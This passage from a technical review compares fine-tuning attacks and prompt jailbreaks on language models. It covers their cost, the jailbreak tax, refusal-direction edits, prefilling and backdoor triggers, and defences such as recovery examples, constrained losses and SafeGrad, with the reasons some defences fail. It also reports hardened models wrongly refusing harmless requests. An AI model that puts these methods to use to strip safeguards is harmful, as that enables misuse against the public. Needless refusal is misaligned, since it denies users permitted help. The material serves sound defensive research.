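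This measure is of limited use for the handwritten prompt, which took someone time to write but no computing. An attacker can also copy a working prompt for free.

Which attack is cheapest therefore depends on how many requests the attacker has. Let c be the cost of an ordinary answer and n the number of requests. Fine-tuning costs F once, a universal prompt costs P once and adds its length, costing d, to every request, and a tailored attack repeats a search of cost T each time:

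fine-tuning: F + n·c

universal prompt: P + n·(c + d)

tailored prompts: n·(T + c + d)

An attacker with only one question will rarely find a better method than a known prompt. Fine-tuning has a one-time cost, which matters little when spread over thousands of questions. It matters little even for a few questions if the attack costs only 20 cents, as the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

### Access, reach and persistence

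Fine-tuning a model requires access to its weights or to a fine-tuning service, while sending it a prompt requires only an account. Some prompt attacks, such as GCG and AutoPrompt, need more access to develop because they use gradients, which a user can get only by having the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can develop the prompt on another model and hope that it also works on the target.

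A fine-tuning attack usually affects requests well outside its training examples. In a policy brief on the experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI notes that fine-tuning on ten examples made models more willing to answer harmful requests on subjects that were not in the training data. A single prompt can also work across many requests, but on the unlearned models such universal prompts usually recovered little. A prompt tailored to one request may work much better on that request and do nothing for the next.

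A prompt attack works only while its text is in the conversation, so the attacker has to send it again in each new one. A model fine-tuned to stop refusing answers harmful requests without any attack text, even from people who know nothing about the attack. Anyone who has its weights can copy and share it, and later changes to the official model don't affect those copies.

The difference is smaller on a company's own servers, where the company can filter requests and answers, update the model, or close an account. Answer filters work on a customer's fine-tuned model as well as on the standard one. Such filters stop many known prompt attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 28 prompt attacks collected at Anthropic did not get past the company's current safeguards. The developer can't filter either kind of attack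 once someone has downloaded the weights.

### How useful the answers are

Researchers can seldom check directly whether an attack gets good answers, because harmful requests rarely have reference answers, and checking a dangerous answer takes expertise and carries risks.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse questions on harmless subjects. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, attacked them, and compared the answers with the correct ones. They define the "jailbreak tax" as

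tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

where A₀ is the original model's accuracy and A₁ is its accuracy on the questions that it answers under attack. Questions that it still refuses don't count, which separates the quality of the answers from the success of the attack.

The attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts. The 70-billion-weight Llama model originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR, which rewrites a question until the model agrees to answer, removed up to 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% of answers correct. Such rewriting can evidently ruin the question or the model's reasoning. Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy, as did a prompt attack that shows the model many examples of compliance, though in one biology test the prompt attack got the model to answer fewer than 20% of the questions.

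This comparison makes fine-tuning look somewhat more effective than it is. The researchers undid the refusals by training the model on questions and correct answers from the subject it had learned to refuse, which also gave it practice in that subject. It would not get this practice from an attacker who trained it on unrelated harmful answers.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested refusals that a company had built in. They reworded math problems to involve harmful subjects, replacing apples with bombs, for example. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time but reduced accuracy by up to 26%. The baseline was similar problems reworded with unicorns and other harmless oddities, so strange wording alone can't explain the loss.

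Prompt attacks do less damage to newer models. Zhu and colleagues applied their 28 attacks to questions from five biology and science tests. For each attack, they used the best result from ten ways of asking the question, as a persistent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original score, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost only 7.7%.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models with 8 and 405 billion weights. The two results are compatible because the attacks differed. Most attacks in the Anthropic study disguised the request in a form that the model first had to decode, and stronger models decode better. An attack that corrupts the question itself would hurt a strong model as much as a weak one.

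The performance loss also depends on the task. Averaged over all the Claude models, prompt attacks reduced performance by 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals performed 40% worse. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such losses for safety. One automated attack got past the company's safeguards and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%.

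Fine-tuning can damage a model too. Microsoft's single-prompt fine-tuning attack impaired instruction following. When Hossain and colleagues chose fine-tuning settings only to maximize harmfulness, Qwen3-8B lost about 41 percentage points on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But an attacker can choose gentler settings, and these still made every model in that study harmful.

Attackers can also remove refusals by editing activations, with little effect on general knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) suppressed a direction associated with refusal in the activations of six models with 8 to 32 billion weights. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, the largest change in score was a drop of 2.1 percentage points, and four of the six models scored slightly higher. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) applied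 a similar edit to versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their abilities fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three.

No study has measured both kinds of attack on the newest models with the same harmless questions. The available results suggest that fine-tuning produces much better answers than prompts that rewrite a request or that a weak model struggles to decode. Fine-tuning has little room to improve on the best prompts when the model is strong.

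### How providers screen fine-tuning

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes how a company that fine-tunes a model for customers can try to stop an attack by filtering the training data, testing the finished model, and moderating what the model writes in use.

Microsoft's 2025 documentation for its Azure service describes the first two. If the service finds harmful content above a set severity in the training data, the job fails, and the customer gets a list of the categories involved and pays nothing. If training goes ahead, the service tests the new model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI also tests finished models. A customer's forum post, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, reproduces a log of OpenAI's service checking a newly trained model against the company's usage policies.

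Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (2025) that screening training data one example at a time cannot catch every attack.

Dataset size is not much of a warning sign either. Google Cloud tells customers that supervised fine-tuning typically uses hundreds to thousands of examples, and that reinforcement learning uses dozens to a few hundred prompts. The 2023 attacks used 10 to 340 examples, so a minimum size would inconvenience ordinary customers but hardly hinder an attacker, who could add more data.

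### What providers offer at the end of 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which was the target of the best-known attacks on closed models. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it did the same for those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

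In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* listed only three versions of GPT-4.1, which were already old, and OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* limited that method to reasoning models. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o shut down on 14 January 2027, as do all customers' fine-tuned versions of them. An attack on a hosted model therefore works only while the company keeps that model running.

Google still lets customers fine-tune its Gemini models on example answers, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or by reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, the customer can supply the code that scores the model's answers, so Google has to check the scoring as well as the data. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* also describes managed training for models such as Llama 3.1, either on all the weights or with LoRA.

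According to the software company Tessl, Amazon's Bedrock service still lets business customers fine-tune Anthropic's Claude.

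## Whether protection against one kind of attack helps against the other

On most of the models that Che and colleagues tested, fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt, but this doesn't show whether the two kinds of attack exploit the same weakness. A more direct test is to harden a model against one kind and then try the other. If the hardening helps against both, the attacks probably share a weakness. If it helps against only one, the result is harder to interpret, because someone who can retrain a model may train the protection away.

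### Teaching a model to return to refusing

Qi and colleagues hardened Llama-2-7B-Chat against prompt attacks by training it on recovery examples. Each example contains a harmful request, the first words of a harmful answer and then, often in mid-sentence, a refusal. The training minimised this loss:

α · E[−log π(r | x, h≤k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a text, and E is an average over examples. In the first term, x is a harmful request, h≤k is the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and r is a refusal. The loss counts only the refusal's tokens, so the model learns to refuse after a harmful opening without learning to write one. The researchers set k to zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100.

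The second term preserves the model's usefulness by pairing an everyday instruction from Alpaca, x′, with the original model's answer, y′. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and made ten passes over 256 harmful requests in batches of 16, for a total of 160 gradient steps. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Recovery examples make a model less likely to start a harmful answer and less likely to continue one. Even a small chance of recovery at each token compounds over a long answer. A model with a hypothetical 5% chance of recovering at each token would produce 100 straight tokens of harmful text less than 1% of the time.

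The table gives harmful-response rates for the original model and the hardened one.

| Attack | Test requests | Original | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
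| Fine-tuning on summaries | HEx-PHI | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on database queries | HEx-PHI | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | HEx-PHI | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on a new, obedient identity | HEx-PHI | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning with a hidden trigger | HEx-PHI | 90.9% | 80.0% |

The last row is a backdoor attack, in which the model learns to refuse as usual unless a trigger phrase appears in the request.

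Hardening helped most against attacks that mainly change how an answer begins. It cut the success of five-token prefilling by 93%, of suffixes on AdvBench by 71% and of harmful fine-tuning by only 38%. The fall for fine-tuning on harmless summaries was 91%, so accidental damage from harmless data seems to have a lot in common with prefilling.

Protection against the backdoor is doubtful. With a learning-rate warm-up, the hardened model did slightly worse than the original, at 83.6% against 80.5%.

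The loss may explain why harmful fine-tuning still works. A hardened model gives a low probability to the next word of a harmful answer, even well past the opening. Training on those words therefore produces large gradients, which change the weights in a direction that undoes the protection added by the recovery examples. This explanation is inferred from the loss rather than measured. The published rates come from the end of 25 passes through the harmful data, so they don't show whether it took more gradient steps to undo the hardened model's refusals than the original's.

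Half of the safety examples were plain refusals, so extra refusal training might account for some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 256 additional refusals did nothing to protect a newer Llama model from fine-tuning on harmless data.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) retested recovery examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. Recovery examples cut the success of prefilling from 23.0% to 0.8%, and that of GCG suffixes from 51.0% to 1.6%. They also lowered the paper's safety measure after LoRA training on the harmless Dolly data, from 21.4% to 4.4%. The paper calls this measure a rejection rate, but its claim of better resistance makes sense only if lower is safer. The suffix result for the original model had a standard deviation of 42.9 points, so a single run could be far from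 the average. Qi and colleagues had handled this variation by running the attack ten times and averaging the three most successful runs.

Released models still have the weakness that recovery examples address. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) tested 23 kinds of prefilling on 50 open models from six providers and found the models highly vulnerable to prefilling, including recent ones that reason before they answer.

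### A refusal direction in the activations

Another candidate for a common weakness lies in a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes a text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

from 128 requests of each kind. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the candidate that controlled refusals best. They call it the refusal direction.

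The researchers found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they studied, which had 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Erasing it from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Google's Gemma-7B, for example, declined to give the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Prompt attacks can suppress the same refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 128 harmful requests in three forms: unchanged, with an optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations at the last token of the prompt. It was high for the unchanged requests and for those with the random suffix, but with the optimised suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

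The researchers also looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Attention heads are the parts of a model that draw information from earlier tokens. These eight normally drew on the request, but the optimised suffix shifted their attention to it.

That experiment covered one model and one suffix. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) later found that jailbreak prompts reduced the similarity between a model's activations and its refusal direction, which supports the same account.

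If harmful fine-tuning weakens this signal too, both kinds of attack act on the same bottleneck. This idea fits Lee and colleagues' finding that copying the original model's activations into a single layer of a fine-tuned model restored its refusals. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreak prompts that worked better on their own also made fine-tuning attacks stronger, though they caution that they had few data points.

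However, one direction can't be the whole mechanism. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests in one benchmark, but to only 22.6% when the researchers restored its default system prompt, standing instructions that stress safety. If refusals depended on that direction alone, the prompt should have made little difference. For Qwen-7B, the rates were much closer, at 74.8% without the system prompt and 79.2% with it, so the mechanism may vary between model families.

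### Models hardened against fine-tuning

Two studies from 2026 tested the opposite direction by attacking hardened models without any training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav applied two defences, TAR and SEAM, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TAR uses simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general ability.

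One attack prefilled the response with a generic, agreeable opening. The other edited the weights to remove the refusal direction, with no gradient steps. The table gives harmful-response rates on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Original | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
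| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Original | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | Original | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

The paper's main result is that these attacks raised success rates on hardened models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The lower figure comes from a one-billion-weight model hardened with TAR, on BeaverTails, and the upper from SEAM on AdvBench. An exception is the TAR model on HarmBench, which already gave harmful answers to 29% of requests before any attack, and neither attack changed that rate much.

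The highest of these rates come from editing the weights, which no prompt can do, so they are not direct evidence about prompt attacks. Prefilling raised SEAM's rates by 4 to 9 percentage points and the original model's by 4 to 7, so SEAM did not make the model noticeably more or less sensitive to prefilling. But the generic opening used for prefilling was a weak attack. Bach and colleagues reached 47.5% on the original Llama-3.1 model with four prefilled tokens, although their test may have used different requests.

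The rates for the weight edit are worst-case figures, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as a success if any version produced a harmful answer. With one version chosen in advance, SEAM's rate was still 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. TAR's rate on BeaverTails rose only from 5% to 6%.

TAR's apparent resistance to the edit is not reliable either. In a second experiment in the same paper, the edit succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests against TAR, compared with 26% in the first. TAR also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%, so some of the low success rates against it may reflect the model's reduced ability rather than better protection.

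The second experiment added RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster, three more defences against harmful fine-tuning. All three lowered the success rate of a fine-tuning attack, by 1 to 20 percentage points, but remained vulnerable to the edit.

Kuo and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which they trained models to stay safe after losing the refusal direction. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this training cut the success rate of attacks that remove the direction from 99% to 65%. It gave no protection against fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.6% of the time without the training and 76.8% with it. On a small Gemma model, the same training cut the success rate of prefilling from 20% to 5%. Protection against one attack that involves no training therefore appears to have extended to another, but not to fine-tuning. Some of the gain may be overcaution, because the share of harmless requests that the Gemma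 model refused rose from zero to 11%.

Combining this training with TAR gave the lowest fine-tuning success in the experiment, 43.0%, and cut the edit's success to 67.0%. This is consistent with the two defences protecting against partly different weaknesses.

The other 2026 study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, reports substantial increases in harmful answers when researchers either combined malicious standing instructions with prefilling or suppressed refusal in the activations. Of its three models, only a one-billion-weight Llama had a safeguard designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, so the study adds just one small model to the evidence on hardening against fine-tuning. The other two were Qwen3.5-9B and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its pretraining.

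In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a conference version of the work by Kuo and colleagues, supplying the opening words of a response had a modest effect on the hardened models, whereas removing the refusal direction had a large one. The models' main weakness may therefore lie in how they produce refusals rather than in how few tokens those refusals cover. This differs slightly from the paper's own conclusion that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment".

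### Different routes to the same answer

The best-known argument for separate causes comes from *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which compared two fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One used ten harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other used ten examples that gave the model a new identity and had it introduce itself before answering. Both raised the average harm score from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5.

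Despite the similar scores, the two kinds of training changed the inside of the model differently. After training on harmful examples, a simple classifier could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the middle layers, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond the 19th layer. After the identity training, it remained about as accurate as in the original model. The harmful examples also lowered the logits of first tokens that begin a refusal by an average of 7.0, compared with 3.9 for the identity training.

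Leong and colleagues then prefilled the attacked models' answers with refusals. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, about half of the unsafe answers remained.

The first-token account explains this badly. A short apology was enough to make even the Llama-2 base model almost harmless. If harmful fine-tuning only restored the base model's openings, a 50-token refusal should have worked at least as well. Fine-tuning had apparently also taught the model to continue with harmful content however its answer began. The two experiments used different requests and judges, which makes the size of the difference uncertain but doesn't easily explain its direction. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes a fine-tuning attack that keeps the refusing opening and changes what follows, so protecting the first few tokens would not stop it.

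Leong and colleagues included no prompt attacks, however, so their result shows only that fine-tuning attacks differ from one another. *HARC* (2026) found that prompt attacks differ too. It tracks two separate directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, while a model reads a prompt. DAN, a role-playing prompt, suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR reversed the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal was active. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as code, suppressed both.

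The PAIR attack succeeded without suppressing the refusal direction, which is hard to explain if refusal depends on a single direction. With both DAN and PAIR, strong harmfulness and refusal signals appeared once the model was writing its answer, but too late to make it refuse.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, finds that prefilling acts on the answer and doesn't need to suppress the signal in the prompt, which stays usable. The paper recommends having a safety classifier read that signal. Leong and colleagues suggest something similar for fine-tuned models, whose middle layers still register harmful requests. A classifier that reads these activations on a company's own servers might therefore catch both kinds of attack, even if they work differently.

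The effect of the recovery examples suggests that the two kinds of attack don't have entirely separate causes. The examples contained no simulated fine-tuning, yet they prevented most of the damage from harmless data and more than a third of the damage from harmful examples. The attacks probably overlap at the start of the answer, but fine-tuning can go further because, unlike a prompt, it changes the model itself and can rebuild what a defence has removed.

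An experiment in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* fits this explanation. Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for weights that helped a model write harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. They removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights in three models, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the eight billion weights in the smallest.

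Harmful answers then became much less common under attacks that involved no training on harmful data. The altered models went back to refusing even when their answers were prefilled with a harmful opening. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text. They kept most of their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more often.

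Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely undid this protection. The remaining weights still held much of the underlying knowledge, and training gave the model a way to use it again. But the recovery was incomplete, and some fine-tuned models copied the form of a harmful answer without its useful content.

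## Fine-tuning with a penalty for drifting from the safe model

A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer chooses the loss, the step size and the contents of each batch, so it can limit how far harmful examples move the model. In 2024 Qi and colleagues proposed doing this with a constrained loss that restricts changes to the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, because refusals depend heavily on those tokens.

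### The constrained loss

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log π(yₜ), summed over the tokens of each training answer. The constrained version minimises

E[ −Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log( π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ) ) ) ]

yₜ is the token at position t of a training answer. π(yₜ) is the probability that the model in training gives this token after the prompt and the answer so far, and π₀(yₜ) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the original safety-trained model. E is the average over the training examples, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The positive number βₜ sets how tight the constraint is at position t.

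The formula is easier to follow in terms of the drift

Δ = log π₀(yₜ) − log π(yₜ)

which is zero before training and turns negative as the token becomes more likely. Each position then adds (2/β) · log(1 + e^(βΔ)) to the loss. For β close to zero, this is approximately Δ plus a constant, and minimising Δ is the same as ordinary fine-tuning. For very large β, it is approximately 2 · max(Δ, 0), which reaches zero as soon as the token is at least as likely as it was originally. Training then has no reason to make the token any likelier.

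The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient at each position, multiplied by a weight

w = 2σ(βΔ) = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where r = π(yₜ)/π₀(yₜ) is the factor by which training has raised the token's probability. Suppose that the original model gave a harmful answer's first token a probability of 0.001 and that training has raised it to 0.01, so that r is 10. At β = 2 the weight is about 0.02, and further training pushes this token up with a fiftieth of the usual force. At β = 0.1 the weight is 0.89, and the constraint makes little difference.

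| β | Weight at the start | After a 10-fold rise | After a 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The weight is always between 0 and 2, so the constraint can weaken the push towards a harmful token but cannot reverse it.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also gives different weights to different parts of a training answer, but it bases them on how safe each part is rather than on how far the model has drifted.

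### Results on Llama-2 and on newer models

The table gives harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI after standard and constrained fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B.

| Training data | Llama-2, standard | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, standard | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| New, obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
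| Hidden trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Llama-2 learned to summarize text and write database queries almost as well with the constraint as without it. The constraint reduced its gains more in mathematics. Standard training raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained training raised it only to 37.4%, about a quarter less improvement. Gemma's accuracy on the same task was no lower with the constraint.

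With β at 0.1 at every position, the harmful examples still produced a rate of 86.2%. Raising β at only the first five positions cut this to 4.6%. With β at 2 at every position, the rate was 0.5%, but mathematics accuracy fell to 2.1%, compared with 25.5% for the original model. A tight constraint therefore doesn't keep the model as it was, perhaps because the loss depends only on the probability of the training token, so the probabilities of other tokens can still change.

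Qi and colleagues also applied the constraint to the version of Llama-2 that they had hardened with recovery examples. The combination was no better overall, giving 5.2% after harmful examples, 3.0% after the identity data and 12.7% with the hidden trigger.

The constraint was much less effective on newer models. Wang and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, fine-tuned several models on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with news classification as the harmless task, the constraint cut the harmful-response rate on HarmBench from 95.0% to 45.5%. With mathematics as the harmless task, the rate was still 80.0%, and accuracy on the task was 56.0%, no better than before training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmful-response rate fell only from 87.0% to 78.5%.

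The length of training may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues trained for three passes in batches of two, or about 7,500 updates, whereas the harmful run on Llama-2 took at most 50. A weight of 0.02 slows the model's shift towards a harmful opening, but the changes can still add up over thousands of updates.

The main objection to this approach is that fine-tuning attacks can bypass defences limited to the first tokens, as *No, of Course I Can!* (ICLR 2026) found.

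### Why the penalty does not slow the first step

Before training, the two models are identical, so every r is 1 and every weight is 2/(1 + 1) = 1 for any β. The first gradient therefore equals that of ordinary fine-tuning, and at the same learning rate the first step produces the same model.

The more familiar remedy, adding a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, has the same gap. For one position the penalty is

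D = Σ π₀(v) · log( π₀(v) / π(v) )

Its gradient is

∇D = −Σ ( π₀(v) / π(v) ) · ∇π(v)

At the start π equals π₀, and this becomes −Σ ∇π(v). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Multiplying the penalty by a thousand leaves its gradient at zero. A penalty on the squared distance between the old and new weights also has zero gradient until the weights have moved.

If a single full-sized gradient step on harmful data could undo a model's refusals, neither the constrained loss nor a KL penalty would prevent it, because both begin to act only at the second step. A KL penalty could then pull the model back, while the constrained loss could only slow further drift.

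Qi and colleagues warned that early steps might break the safety training before the constraint takes effect, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps. If such a warm-up starts at a tenth of the full rate, the first six steps together move the model only about as far as two steps at the full rate. The next table separates the warm-up's effect on Llama-2 from the constraint's.

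| Training data | Neither | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| New, obedient identity | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Hidden trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The identity data fit the argument best. Neither the warm-up nor the constraint did enough alone, but together they cut the rate to 8.1%, as one would expect if full-sized early steps do the damage before the weights w fall. For summaries, the warm-up accounted for nearly all of the fall from 23.4% to 3.2%. But the early steps don't always decide the outcome, since the constraint worked without a warm-up on the hidden trigger and the database queries.

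A provider can protect the first step in three main ways. It can make the step smaller, which under Adam means lowering the learning rate, because scaling down the loss or clipping the gradient leaves the first step almost unchanged. It can use projection to remove the part of the update that would damage safety. It can also train on separate safety data, whose gradient isn't zero at the start unless the model already gives exactly the desired refusals with certainty.

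### Mixing in safety examples

Adding refusals to the training data is the oldest of these methods. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned three base models with LoRA. Without the safety examples, 44 of 50 hand-checked answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the models substantially safer, with no clear loss on general tests.

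With 2,000 safety examples, the model treated more than half of 50 harmless prompts as dangerous. The prompts used alarming words innocently, as in a question about killing weeds. Models trained to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse requests phrased as instructions.

These base models had no earlier safety training, so the experiment shows how to teach refusals during fine-tuning rather than how to preserve them. The experiment also included no attacker. When the customer's data contain harmful answers, they work against the safety examples, and later tests show how quickly the harmful answers override them.

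In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) mixed 100 safety examples into 1,000 customer examples and fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on them. When 5% of the customer's data were harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of test prompts. At 25%, when harmful examples outnumbered safety examples by five to two, it gave unsafe answers to 37.5%, compared with 53.8% without any defence.

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend on Llama-3-8B. As the harmful share of the training data rose from 10% to 50%, mixing in safety examples gave a rate of harmful answers that rose from 6.4% to 53.7%. Lisa, a method that alternates between training on safety data and customer data and penalises large changes in the model's weights between the two, had a rate that rose from 5.3% to 49.2%.

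One possible reason is that refusals initially produce much smaller gradients than harmful answers. In the invented example used to explain the six-step attack, the model gives a refusing first token a probability of 0.96 and a complying one 0.03. Training on a refusal produces a gradient of 0.04 on the refusing token's logit, while training on compliance produces one of 0.97 on the complying token's. At the start, it would take about 24 refusals to match the gradient from one harmful answer. The gradient from each refusal grows only as the model becomes less likely to refuse.

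The first step also depends partly on chance. If a provider mixes 100 safety examples into 1,000 others and draws batches of 10, the first batch has a 39% chance of containing no safety examples. Computing a safety gradient separately at every step avoids this.

### Removing the part of the gradient that conflicts with safety

SafeGrad computes two gradients at each step: u from the customer's data and s from a trusted safety set. If u · s is negative, a small step along the customer's gradient would increase the safety loss. The method then replaces u with

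u′ = u − ( (u · s) / |s|² ) · s

which is at right angles to s, and updates the model with u′ + ρs, where ρ is usually 1. For example, with u = (3, −1) and s = (0, 2), the product is −2, so u′ = (3, 0). The step keeps everything the customer's data asked for except the part that opposed safety.

The two gradients hardly conflict on harmless data, where their cosine similarity was 0.02. It was −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was.

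SafeGrad kept Gemma-3-4B's rate of unsafe answers between 3.3% and 4.4% as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 25%. Accuracy on the customer's task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The method worked about as well on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where unsafe answers averaged 2.9% and 5.8%.

The projection may not account for most of the benefit. At a cosine of −0.05, it removes only 0.25% of the squared length of the customer's gradient. The added term ρs probably contributes much of the benefit. It comes from a fresh batch of safety data at every step, which provides far more safety training than the version with 100 examples mixed in.

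The choice of safety loss also made a large difference. By default, Yi and colleagues penalise the KL divergence from the original model on harmful prompts. With 10 safety examples, the unsafe-answer rate was 4.6% with this penalty and 31.5% with ordinary training on written refusals. With 100 examples and a fifth of the customer's data harmful, the rates were 4.4% and 11.7%. The KL version used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as undefended fine-tuning, and the version with written refusals used about twice as much.

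The better version gives no protection on the first step. Its safety gradient, s, comes from a KL divergence that starts at its minimum, so s is zero, no conflict is detected, and the model takes an ordinary step. The version trained on written refusals has a safety gradient from the start. Even then, Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the change in the weights is no longer exactly at right angles to s.

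Other projection methods take their direction from weights available before fine-tuning. *SafeLoRA* uses the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and its base version. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), it projects a LoRA update towards that difference if the update departs too far from it. *AsFT* uses the same difference as an anchor during fine-tuning and restricts updates to a narrow region around it.

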